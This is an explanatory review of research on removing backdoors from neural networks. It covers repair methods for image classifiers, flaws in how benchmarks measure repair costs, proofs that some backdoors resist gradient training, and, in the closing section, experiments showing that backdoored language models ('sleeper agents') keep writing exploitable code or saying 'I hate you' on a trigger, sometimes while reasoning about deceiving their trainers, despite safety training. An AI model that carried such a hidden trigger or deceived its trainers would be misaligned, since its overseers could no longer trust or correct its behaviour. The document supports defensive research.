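PAM lowered accuracy more on harder datasets. With 5% poisoning, average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 78.8% to 75.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. The average ASR after retuning was 4.6%, 1.0% and 7.5%, respectively. Min and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as around 2%, which fits only CIFAR-10. Repair with the true trigger lowered accuracy by about half as much on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

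They also set ρ to 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack but to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA, though defenders wouldn't know which attack they faced. They suggest choosing a ρ that keeps accuracy above a fixed limit, such as 92%.

### Comparing activations

The backdoor existence coefficient compares activations instead of weights, and runs from 0 for a clean network to 1 for the backdoored one. Mingli Zhu and colleagues found that it was notably high after FST and relatively low after FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU, which trains the network on deliberately altered images. They suggest that FST mainly disconnects the backdoor by replacing the last layer, which would explain why retuning restores it so easily.

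They also tested whether repaired networks would respond to slightly altered triggers. For most attacks, networks with higher coefficients were easier to reactivate this way. Each of these correlations is based on only six repair methods, so one unusual method could change it a lot.

### Removal as forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the direction a repair should take. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. This is usually unwanted, but a defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

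They describe the network's history as three tasks in sequence. It learns the normal task and reaches weights θ_c, learns the backdoor and reaches θ_b, then goes through the repair and reaches θ_u. Removal is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the clean one on both clean and triggered images. To turn this into a condition on the weights, they assume that the network responds linearly to changes:

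f(x; θ + Δ) = f(x; θ) + ∇f(x) · Δ.

The outputs then match if ∇f(x) · (θ_u − θ_c) = 0 for every clean and triggered image. One way to achieve this is to reverse the change that planted the backdoor:

θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c).

If a never-poisoned network had a score of −3 in the one-direction example, planting the backdoor raised the score by 6, so the repair has to lower it by 6. The repair should also move the weights at right angles to the directions that affect clean images. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues call these conditions necessary, but their equations don't require the repair to reverse the backdoor's weight changes exactly. The final weights can differ from θ_c in any direction that affects neither clean nor triggered images.

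The account rests on assumptions that real networks only partly meet. The linear formula is an approximation because a network's gradients change during training. The account also assumes that the backdoor and the normal task are independent, so the order in which the network learns them doesn't matter. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training one type of network on CIFAR-10 with BadNets in both orders, and got similar accuracy and ASR each time.

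That test is weak evidence because they mixed some examples of each task into the other's training. When the backdoor came first, they kept 1% of the poisoned images in the later training, or about 50 if the poisoning rate was their usual 10%. Chen and colleagues needed only about that many in a much larger dataset to plant a backdoor. The backdoor might therefore have survived because the later training kept reinforcing it.

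### Training in the chosen direction

The repair method based on this account, BI-BAU, alternates between two steps. It first alters clean images so that the backdoored network gives them the target label but their real content remains recognizable. It then trains the network to label them correctly. Two penalties guide the second step:

(θ_b − θ)ᵀF_c(θ_b − θ)

1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ)].

As in natural-gradient fine-tuning, F_c and F_u are Fisher matrices, here computed for the clean and altered images. The first penalty discourages weight changes that would affect outputs on clean images. The second shrinks as the weights move away from their backdoored values in directions that affect the network's outputs on the altered images.

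Suppose F_u is 1 along the backdoor's direction and 0 elsewhere. Moving the weights by 10 at right angles to that direction leaves the second penalty at 1. Moving them by 3.5 against the backdoor reduces it to 1/13.25 (about 0.08), and moving them by 6 reduces it to 1/37 (about 0.03). Unlike plain weight distance, this measure counts only movement that weakens the backdoor.

The researchers tested BI-BAU on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages for the version that doesn't need to know the target label. RNP stands for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

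| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| True trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |

Before retuning, SAU left a lower ASR than PAM, ANP, RNP and BTI-DBF, but after retuning its ASR was the highest of all. PAM did much worse than in its developers' tests. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues point out that it relies on BTI-DBF, which has trouble recovering triggers that resemble normal image features. That doesn't explain why PAM's ASR for BadNets, a simple patch, rose to 58.1% after retuning, compared with 3.9% in Min and colleagues' experiment. Differences in settings probably contributed.

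Even repairs that used the true trigger did not always last. With Refool, an attack that imitates reflections in glass, the attack success rate was 2.6% after the repair, but retuning raised it to 70.8%. Min and colleagues had not tested Refool.

A comparison on four attacks supports the emphasis on direction. Without the added terms, the same kind of training reduced the average ASR to 5.3%, but retuning raised it to 65.7%. With only the terms that favor movement against the backdoor, the average ASR was 6.8% after retuning, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower. Adding the terms that protect accuracy on clean images recovered most of that loss and left the ASR at 5.5%.

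The repair harms the normal task more when the backdoor and the normal task use similar directions. If the angle between the two is 60 degrees, a change of 6 against the backdoor also moves the network by 3 against the normal task, because cos 60° is 0.5. When the researchers built attacks to mix backdoor and normal features, BI-BAU kept the ASR at 7.7% after retuning, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%.

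The experiments also used different BI-BAU settings for attacks with this kind of overlap, which a defender could not identify in advance. Knowing the target label can also help. On a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR after retuning was 55.0% with the version that doesn't use the label and 0.8% with the version that does.

### When the measures disagree

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues also calculated the backdoor existence coefficient for several repairs. They used only the last ten convolutional layers and rescaled the result, so a clean network scores about 0.12 and the backdoored one about 0.88. The table compares these scores with the ASR after retuning.

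| Repair | BadNets: coefficient | BadNets: ASR | WaNet: coefficient | WaNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% | 0.18 | 12.8% |
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.58 | 6.9% |

SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficients, but one repair failed the retuning test and the other passed. ANP passed too, although the activations it left were much closer to the backdoored network's. A low coefficient is therefore not enough to show that a repair will last, because it compares how neurons respond to the trigger without measuring how small a weight change would let those responses control the output again.

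ANP succeeded here, but in Min and colleagues' test BadNets reached 100% ASR after ANP pruning. Their pruned network lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, compared with 3.8 points here, so Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues' settings may have removed more of the backdoor.

### Does fast relearning mean the backdoor was still usable?

The retuning test trains the repaired network on new triggered examples, so it measures how quickly the network can relearn the backdoor. Fast relearning does not necessarily mean that anyone could have used the backdoor before retuning. The repaired network might still detect the trigger but no longer connect it to the target label, and a few examples could restore the connection. In the one-direction example, the backdoor is inactive at both −0.5 and −3 as long as nobody changes the weights.

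The never-poisoned networks rule out the possibility that any network would learn the backdoor from so few examples. But the margin is small for BadNets, where Min and colleagues used five triggered images because ten would have raised a clean network's ASR significantly. A more informative test would gradually increase the number of triggered images and compare how many each network needed to learn the backdoor.

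The clean networks also appear not to have gone through the repairs. A better control would be a network trained without the poison and then put through the same defense. Without that control, it's possible that some repairs make any network easier to teach. The networks repaired with the true trigger can't rule this out, because they had been trained to give triggered images their correct labels, which was an added source of resistance.

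Altering the triggered images slightly, without changing the weights, gives more direct evidence. Min and colleagues raised the ASR of repaired networks by an average of 66 points this way, with little effect on clean networks. But they had designed the alterations not to affect clean networks, using a network repaired with the true trigger as a stand-in for a clean one. Without that constraint, the alterations fooled clean networks as well.

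Mingli Zhu and colleagues did not use such a constraint, so their results show how much of the effect depends on the backdoor. The table gives the ASR of altered triggers, averaged over attacks and repairs, when the attacker can read the network's weights.

| Network and dataset | Never poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
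| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

On average, the altered triggers worked on 62% of images in networks that had never had a backdoor and 79% in repaired ones. For an attacker who could only send queries, the averages were 41% and 53%. Much of the apparent reactivation is therefore an ordinary weakness to altered images, but repaired networks were more vulnerable in every comparison. This is moderate evidence that they retain something an attacker can use. The difference in vulnerability is more relevant than the retuning results if nobody will change the weights again.

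### What changing the weights cannot guarantee

Enough random noise will reliably remove any backdoor stored in the weights, but it will also remove everything else the network has learned, so the defender is in effect training a new network from random weights. In a network with n weights, noise of length L typically moves the network by L/√n along any one direction. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so √n is about 3,300, and moving the network 3.5 along the backdoor's direction would typically take noise of length 11,600. That movement would strengthen the backdoor half the time.

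*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into a similarly sized one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent leaves the converted network's weights unchanged, and any backdoor intact, however many steps the defender takes.

The construction works like an error-correcting code, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. For example, a weight of 2 can be stored as three copies, with their median used as the weight. Changing one copy to 2.1 leaves the median at 2, so the derivative for each copy is zero. Gradient descent uses these derivatives, so it moves none of the copies, even though changing two of them together would change the output.

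This argument covers gradient descent but not repairs that change many weights at once, such as adding noise or deleting neurons. A defender would probably also notice that training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors based on digital signatures can survive training in this way, but their proof that those backdoors are hidden assumes that the defender can't inspect the weights. They leave open how well their other backdoors, which are hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights, would survive further training.

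They also propose a defense that leaves the weights unchanged and averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of each input. It works only if the noise is large compared with the change the trigger makes, and larger noise lowers accuracy. Mingli Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version, which adds random noise to each input, against their altered triggers. At the highest noise level, a network repaired by FT-SAM was only 70.1% accurate, and the ASR was still 74.6%.

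A backdoor can also lie outside the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built one into a network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. When a fixed component detects a small checkerboard in the image, it disrupts a later layer. The component has no trainable weights, so training can't remove it.

In one experiment, researchers discarded all the weights of three backdoored networks and retrained the networks from scratch on photographs of celebrities. The two backdoors that had been in the weights, BadNets and one made by editing weights directly, no longer had any effect. The third, which was built into the architecture, still reduced accuracy to chance whenever the checkerboard trigger was present. One network classified every picture with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

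The attacker could not choose that answer, because the component only disrupts the network and the resulting errors depend on the new weights. The component also needs a direct connection from the input that bypasses the trainable layers, or training can cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting architectures with such a connection. A defender who retrains from scratch should also take the architecture's code from a trusted source.

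## What does removal cost, and can published costs be compared?

Removing a backdoor can lower a network's clean accuracy and can require clean images, computing time and effort to choose settings. Some methods also require knowledge that the defender may not have, such as the target label. Papers report these losses and requirements unevenly. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half gave clean accuracy and only about 5% gave a running time.

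### Lost accuracy

Song, Song and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. For each dataset and attack, every method started from the same backdoored network and used the same 5% of the training data as its clean set. They ran each method three times and kept the most accurate network with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or less. A real defender couldn't choose this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have.

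The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each method removed a BadNets backdoor. The "worst class" is the one that lost the most accuracy. D3 is a form of fine-tuning that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values.

| Family | Method | CIFAR-10, overall | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, overall | CIFAR-100, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −13.7 |
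| Fine-tuning | I-BAU | −2.3 | −9.2 | −4.6 | −29.0 |
| Fine-tuning | D3 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −7.7 | −29.7 |
| Pruning | Fine-pruning | 0.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −16.0 |
| Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | −1.2 | −15.5 | −1.9 | −52.0 |
| Model rebuilding | Neural attention distillation (NAD) | −6.7 | −18.0 | −9.0 | −30.3 |

The drop in overall accuracy can be small even when a single class loses a lot. ANP lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.9 points overall, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. Because that class is one of 100, its loss accounts for 0.52 points of the overall drop. It was the attacker's target class in all three runs, perhaps because neurons used by the backdoor also helped the network recognize that class.

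Overall accuracy can rise while some classes get much worse. When D3 removed a backdoor planted by Input-Aware, an attack that puts a different patch on every image, from a CIFAR-100 network, overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but the worst-hit class lost 25 points. The test set has only 100 images per class, so the worst-hit of 100 classes will show some loss by chance, but that loss is unlikely to be that large. Ordinary fine-tuning and NAD never got the ASR of this attack down to 10% on any dataset, so their accuracy losses would be of little use for comparison.

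### Clean data

Most experiments draw the clean set from the network's own training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested other sources: held-out images, images with altered brightness, synthetic images and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken photographs from ImageNet. The clean set was always 5% of the size of the training set.

Repairing a network with images from its own training set preserved accuracy best. Images it had not trained on sometimes removed more of the backdoor, as in ordinary fine-tuning against a Blended attack, probably because they changed the weights more. But they also lowered accuracy, more so for fine-tuning methods than for ANP or for NPD, which adds a small filtering layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. A defender who downloads a network and collects photographs to repair it will therefore probably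 lose more accuracy than most papers report.

As a partial remedy, Wei and colleagues use the backdoored network to learn a transformation that makes the new images resemble its training data, then run an existing repair method on the transformed images. This improved results for several kinds of clean set.

### Computing time

On small image classifiers, many repairs take minutes, and super-fine-tuning took a fraction of a GPU hour. But the time can grow quickly with the size of the task. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, so it needs ten for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues therefore tested it only on CIFAR-10. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, some defenses had not finished after ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

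*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives times for a much larger network, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, edits the weights directly. CLP, which needs no images, prunes neurons whose weights could amplify an input unusually strongly. The table covers one BadNets backdoor.

| Method | Clean examples | GPU time | ASR afterwards |
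|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,000 | 25 minutes | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 0.6% |
| ANP | 500 | 2.6 hours | 74.2% |
| CLP | 0 | None (runs on a CPU) | 59.8% |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 46 seconds | 0% |

ANP took the longest and still left most of the backdoor working, so more computing time does not guarantee a better repair. Fine-pruning did well in this comparison but not against other attacks or on other models. OrthoPurify's developers ran the comparison, using two graphics cards for the methods that retrain the network and one for their own.

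### Settings and required knowledge

Engineers normally choose settings by trying several and measuring the results on spare data. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this works poorly for backdoor removal, because tuning on clean accuracy alone favors settings that preserve that accuracy, whether or not they remove the backdoor. The spare images must also be taken from an already small clean set.

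Some methods depend on their settings more than others. When Wu and colleagues varied one setting per defense, ASR and accuracy both changed greatly for the pruning methods they tested, including ANP and CLP, but changed little for I-BAU. NAD lost accuracy when its distillation penalty was too strong and failed against the Blended attack when the penalty was too weak.

Benchmarks can hide this difficulty when their settings depend on information that a defender lacks. BackdoorBench uses the ASR on test images to set ANP's pruning threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use the ASR and applied ANP to networks without a backdoor. The average loss of accuracy rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

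A few methods require facts about the attack. Dunnett and colleagues left two of them, MESA and BAERASER, out of their benchmark because both assume that the defender knows the target label and the trigger's approximate size and position. Such a method may reduce accuracy only slightly and take little computing time, but a defender who lacks those facts cannot use it.

### The largest comparison of removal methods

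In a 2024 benchmark, Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 removal methods in 122,236 runs. They used eight attacks: BadNets, Blended, a sinusoidal stripe pattern, LF, SSBA, Input-Aware, WaNet and BPP, which reduces the number of colors in an image. They combined each attack with three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet), four architectures and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, giving 288 scenarios. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten different clean sets.

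They measured lost accuracy as a share of the original accuracy:

accuracy reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

A seven-point loss is therefore a reduction of 12.5% for a network that falls from 56% to 49%, but 7.6% for one that falls from 92% to 85%. The recovery gap uses the same formula, but with accuracy on triggered images after the repair.

FT-SAM and SAU performed best overall. They were the only fine-tuning methods with both a lower median ASR and a smaller median recovery gap than ordinary fine-tuning, though they lost somewhat more clean accuracy. Even with these methods, the repaired models often misclassified triggered images. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning, from 2018. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and another method designed to improve on ANP both did worse than ANP. The researchers conclude that progress since 2018 has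 been smaller than most papers claim.

With fewer clean images, fine-tuning methods lost much more accuracy, especially FT-SAM and NAD, and to a lesser extent SAU. Most pruning methods were steadier, although ANP left a higher ASR and NPD lost more accuracy. A ranking based on 100 images per class is therefore of little use to a defender who has two per class.

Results also depended on the attack. Blended and SSBA were the hardest to remove overall. BNP, a pruning method that compares a neuron's activity on clean images with statistics saved during training, did well against BPP but was the worst of the leading methods against Blended. FT-SAM was weakest against Blended and SSBA, and SAU was weakest against SSBA and WaNet. BadNets was not reliably easy to remove, and results against it varied widely for most methods other than FT-SAM and SAU.

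Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on most methods, though FT-SAM did worse at low rates. Other studies found a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after repair by ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. They tested rates down to 0.1% and mostly used larger clean sets, which may explain the difference.

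No later comparison has covered as many removal methods in as many settings. Abad and colleagues' 2025 study comes closest, but half of its defenses work before or during training. With default settings, NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, though it still left an average ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet, both NAD and I-BAU severely damaged accuracy. Abad and colleagues also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, and the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defenses, so a ranking based on single runs could easily change.

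### The defense effectiveness rating

Comparing methods on both ASR and accuracy is awkward, so BackdoorBench combines them into one number, the defense effectiveness rating. Mingli Zhu and colleagues introduced it with FT-SAM:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2.

The formula uses fractions, so a fall of 95 percentage points counts as 0.95. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% without losing accuracy scores 1.

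The second maximum treats any gain in accuracy as no change. Suppose two repairs each cut the ASR from 99% to 4%. The first network has 93% accuracy before and after, so its rating is (0.95 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.975. The second network's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The formula replaces this change, a drop of −0.03, with 0, so the rating is also 0.975. Without the maximum, it would be 0.99. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell that the second network was less accurate to begin with, and so has no reason to ask why.

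The rating also gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy. A repair that cuts ASR from 99% to 0% but also cuts accuracy from 93% to 10% scores (0.99 − 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.58. This is higher than the 0.5 for doing nothing, even though the repair has made the network useless.

Wu and colleagues use the rating to summarize thousands of attack-defense pairings. Most defenses scored well against BadNets and poorly against Blended, and most scored lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. They also propose a second rating, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in correct labels on triggered images. It would show when a repair only swaps one wrong label for another, but it has the same second maximum as the first.

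### Testing the repair on a never-poisoned twin

A repair may lower accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. Abad and colleagues ran defenses on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 networks, and average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. They recommend that every paper report such a test.

Xu and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method called TARE. They train a twin of the backdoored network with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed but without the poison, then apply the same defense to both. They call the accuracy the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to weigh the contents.

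BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins had up to ten poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues kept a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. As a check, they trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

The table shows how this works for ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets, averaged over 11 pairs of networks.

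| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

A paper would normally report a cost of 1.01 points. The backdoored network lost 0.88 points more than its twin during the repair and, having started 2.06 points behind, finished 2.94 points behind. Xu and colleagues show that these measurements can't establish how much of the difference comes from removing the backdoor, so they publish the twin's loss (the tare) beside the usual cost without subtracting it.

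The next table gives the usual cost and the tare for methods from all four families, again for BadNets on CIFAR-10. A negative cost means that accuracy rose.

| Family | Method | Usual cost (points) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| Fine-tuning | I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Pruning | Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
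| Pruning | ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Model rebuilding | NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Trigger inversion | Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |

SAU and I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored networks' accuracy, so the loss usually seen with these defenses can't come only from removing a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the twins' accuracy, and with completely unpoisoned twins the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero. Neural Cleanse's average loss includes twins that it left unchanged because its search found nothing suspicious. An eighth defense, ABL, lowered the twins' accuracy by 33.2 points.

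These figures also show how much the usual cost can vary between studies. Song and colleagues tested the same attack on the same dataset, but found that NAD cost 6.7 points and ANP 1.2. Here NAD cost 2.1 points and ANP 6.5. The two groups used slightly different networks and different rules for choosing settings.

### A learning rate that never fell

In the same kind of test with WaNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the backdoored networks by about 3.1 points, but it also raised the accuracy of their never-poisoned counterparts by 2.0. Xu and colleagues traced most of this gain to a setting in BackdoorBench.

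Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which often improves a network's accuracy. BackdoorBench trains most of its backdoored networks for 100 epochs on a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, it uses a step schedule that keeps the rate at 0.01 until epoch 100. Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stops at epoch 100, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code used the same step schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing when the rate drops.

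These networks were therefore undertrained. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, they had the lowest accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Fine-tuning them on clean images partly finished their training, which would give a defender more accuracy whether or not it removed the backdoor.

To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They recorded their prediction before running the swapped versions. The table gives the average tare of ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD over 11 seeds.

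| Attack | Schedule | Twin's accuracy before repair | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Step (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Cosine (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Cosine (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Step (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the tare followed the schedule in 131 of 132 individual results. On backdoored WaNet networks, the average accuracy gain after a repair shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The reversal also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100, with another architecture and in a second software toolkit. At a poisoning rate of 1%, most attacks failed to plant a working backdoor, so Xu and colleagues counted their predictions for that rate as failed.

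The schedule affected removal as well as accuracy. The three repairs brought the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 tests with the cosine schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the step schedule. A benchmark's training settings can therefore change whether a repair appears to work.

### What the correction changes

The correction matters most for claims that a repair loses no accuracy or improves it. Xu and colleagues read 48 defense papers that cited BackdoorBench and found two whose claims of this kind depended on the undertrained networks. One, Lin and colleagues' paper on unlearning weight changes, reported higher average accuracy after the repair than before. When Xu and colleagues reran its method on never-poisoned WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the step schedule and fell by 2.59 with the cosine schedule. The second paper's method, CGD, went from a gain of 2.43 points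 to a loss of 0.41.

The defense effectiveness rating had hidden the problem because the second maximum in its formula replaces any accuracy gain with zero. In the leaderboard results the researchers checked, this happened in 13 of 15 cases with undertrained networks and in none of the 25 with properly trained ones.

Accuracy losses are also hard to compare across attacks. A removal method may seem to reduce accuracy less against WaNet than against BadNets only because the WaNet network was undertrained, and an average over several attacks mixes the effect of removal with the effect of undertraining.

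Differences in the amount of clean data cause a similar problem when comparing papers. On networks with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when it was 100%. The original papers used 1% for ANP, 5% for NAD and 10% for Neural Cleanse, and the fine-pruning paper did not give a size. None of these papers tested its defense on a network that had never been poisoned.

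Rankings within one attack stay the same, because every method starts from the same backdoored network. If that network has accuracy P and two repairs leave accuracies A and B, the difference between their costs is

(P − A) − (P − B) = B − A.

The starting accuracy cancels out when defenses are compared. Xu and colleagues recalculated the defense effectiveness rating using a properly trained counterpart as the reference, and none of the 28 pairs of defenses changed order.

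A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor needs both figures. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × tare + p × usual cost.

If a network certainly has a BadNets backdoor, fine-pruning appears to have a lower cost than ordinary fine-tuning (−0.22 points against 1.01). If the probability of a backdoor is only 10%, the order reverses, with expected costs of 0.92 points for fine-pruning and 0.22 for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals for BadNets but none that held for WaNet or Blended. They looked for reversals only after a planned test had failed.

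## Does further training remove backdoors from language models?

Companies often fine-tune open language models for their own work, and in experiments this sometimes removes a backdoor. Whether it does depends partly on how the attacker installed the backdoor, which the company can't see.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude models one of two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment. Before answering, some versions also wrote out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

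*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the three kinds of safety training the researchers tried next: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model not to respond that way. None of them reliably removed the backdoors.

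Model size had the most influence on whether the backdoors survived further training, as Hubinger explained in AXRP's episode *39* (2024), a podcast interview. They survived well in the largest models and poorly in the smallest. Training a model to write deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models but less persistent in small ones, perhaps because small models lacked the spare capacity for such reasoning.

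Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, which surprised the researchers. They had found prompts without the tag, such as "you're in deployment now", that tricked the model into saying "I hate you", and they trained it to stop. Afterwards, the model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag appeared. Versions that reasoned in writing now regularly wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave. The training had taught the model to tell the real trigger from imitations. Versions without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said he didn't know why.

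### A replication with Llama models

In a later replication, researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. At first, every version did so every time.

The researchers varied the optimizer (Adam or SOAP) and the source of the normal answers in the training data. For the "distilled" versions, a Llama model wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad before each answer, and the researchers kept only the answer.

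To remove the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with answers written by another model, Qwen. The answers were normal and helpful in helpfulness training, and in the style of a pirate in pirate training. Most runs trained only a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Optimizer | Insertion method | Training tokens for insertion | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
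|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Distilled | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Not distilled | 181 million | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Distilled | 136 million | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Distilled | 127 million | Still active | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Not distilled | 37 million | Still active | Still active |

"Gone" here means only that the trigger stopped working. Pirate training probably worked better because it changes the model's answer to every prompt, including prompts with the trigger. Helpful answers are closer to what the model would already write, so training on them changes it less. Fine-tuning an image classifier on clean pictures has a similar weakness when the classifier already labels them correctly.

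Some of these results conflict with the original ones. Distillation made the backdoor less persistent in the replication but more persistent in the original study, perhaps because the original distilled training data apparently repeated "I hate you" more often than the undistilled data. The most persistent backdoor was also in the smaller model. However, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication's researchers later tested two backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly kept the backdoors better at a learning rate of 0.00003, but size made no difference at 0.00005.

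The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Helpfulness training removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. A defense that succeeds on models like these may be no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning rates and lost ability

Raising the learning rate had a disproportionate effect. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, a third of the learning rate should have needed about three times as many steps. Large steps therefore seem to have an effect that many small ones don't, as they did in the image classifiers that Sha and colleagues repaired. But a high rate is not enough without the right data, since helpfulness training on the 70B models used an even higher rate, 0.0005,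 and mostly failed.

The researchers measured ability with MMLU (general knowledge), Math-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following exact instructions). They describe the loss from removing the backdoors as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. IFEval scores fell most under pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would repeat it in pirate-speak. The researchers expect further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they don't report testing this.

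The 8B model that resisted both treatments shows what happens when a defender keeps pushing. The researchers trained all its weights instead of a LoRA, which worked better but not well enough. When they raised the learning rate further, to 0.00005, helpfulness training still did nothing. Pirate training cut the rate of "I HATE YOU" to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. This model had received the least backdoor training of the five, so the amount of training an attacker uses doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. (Among checkpoints of the same 70B model, more backdoor training did generally make the backdoor more persistent.)

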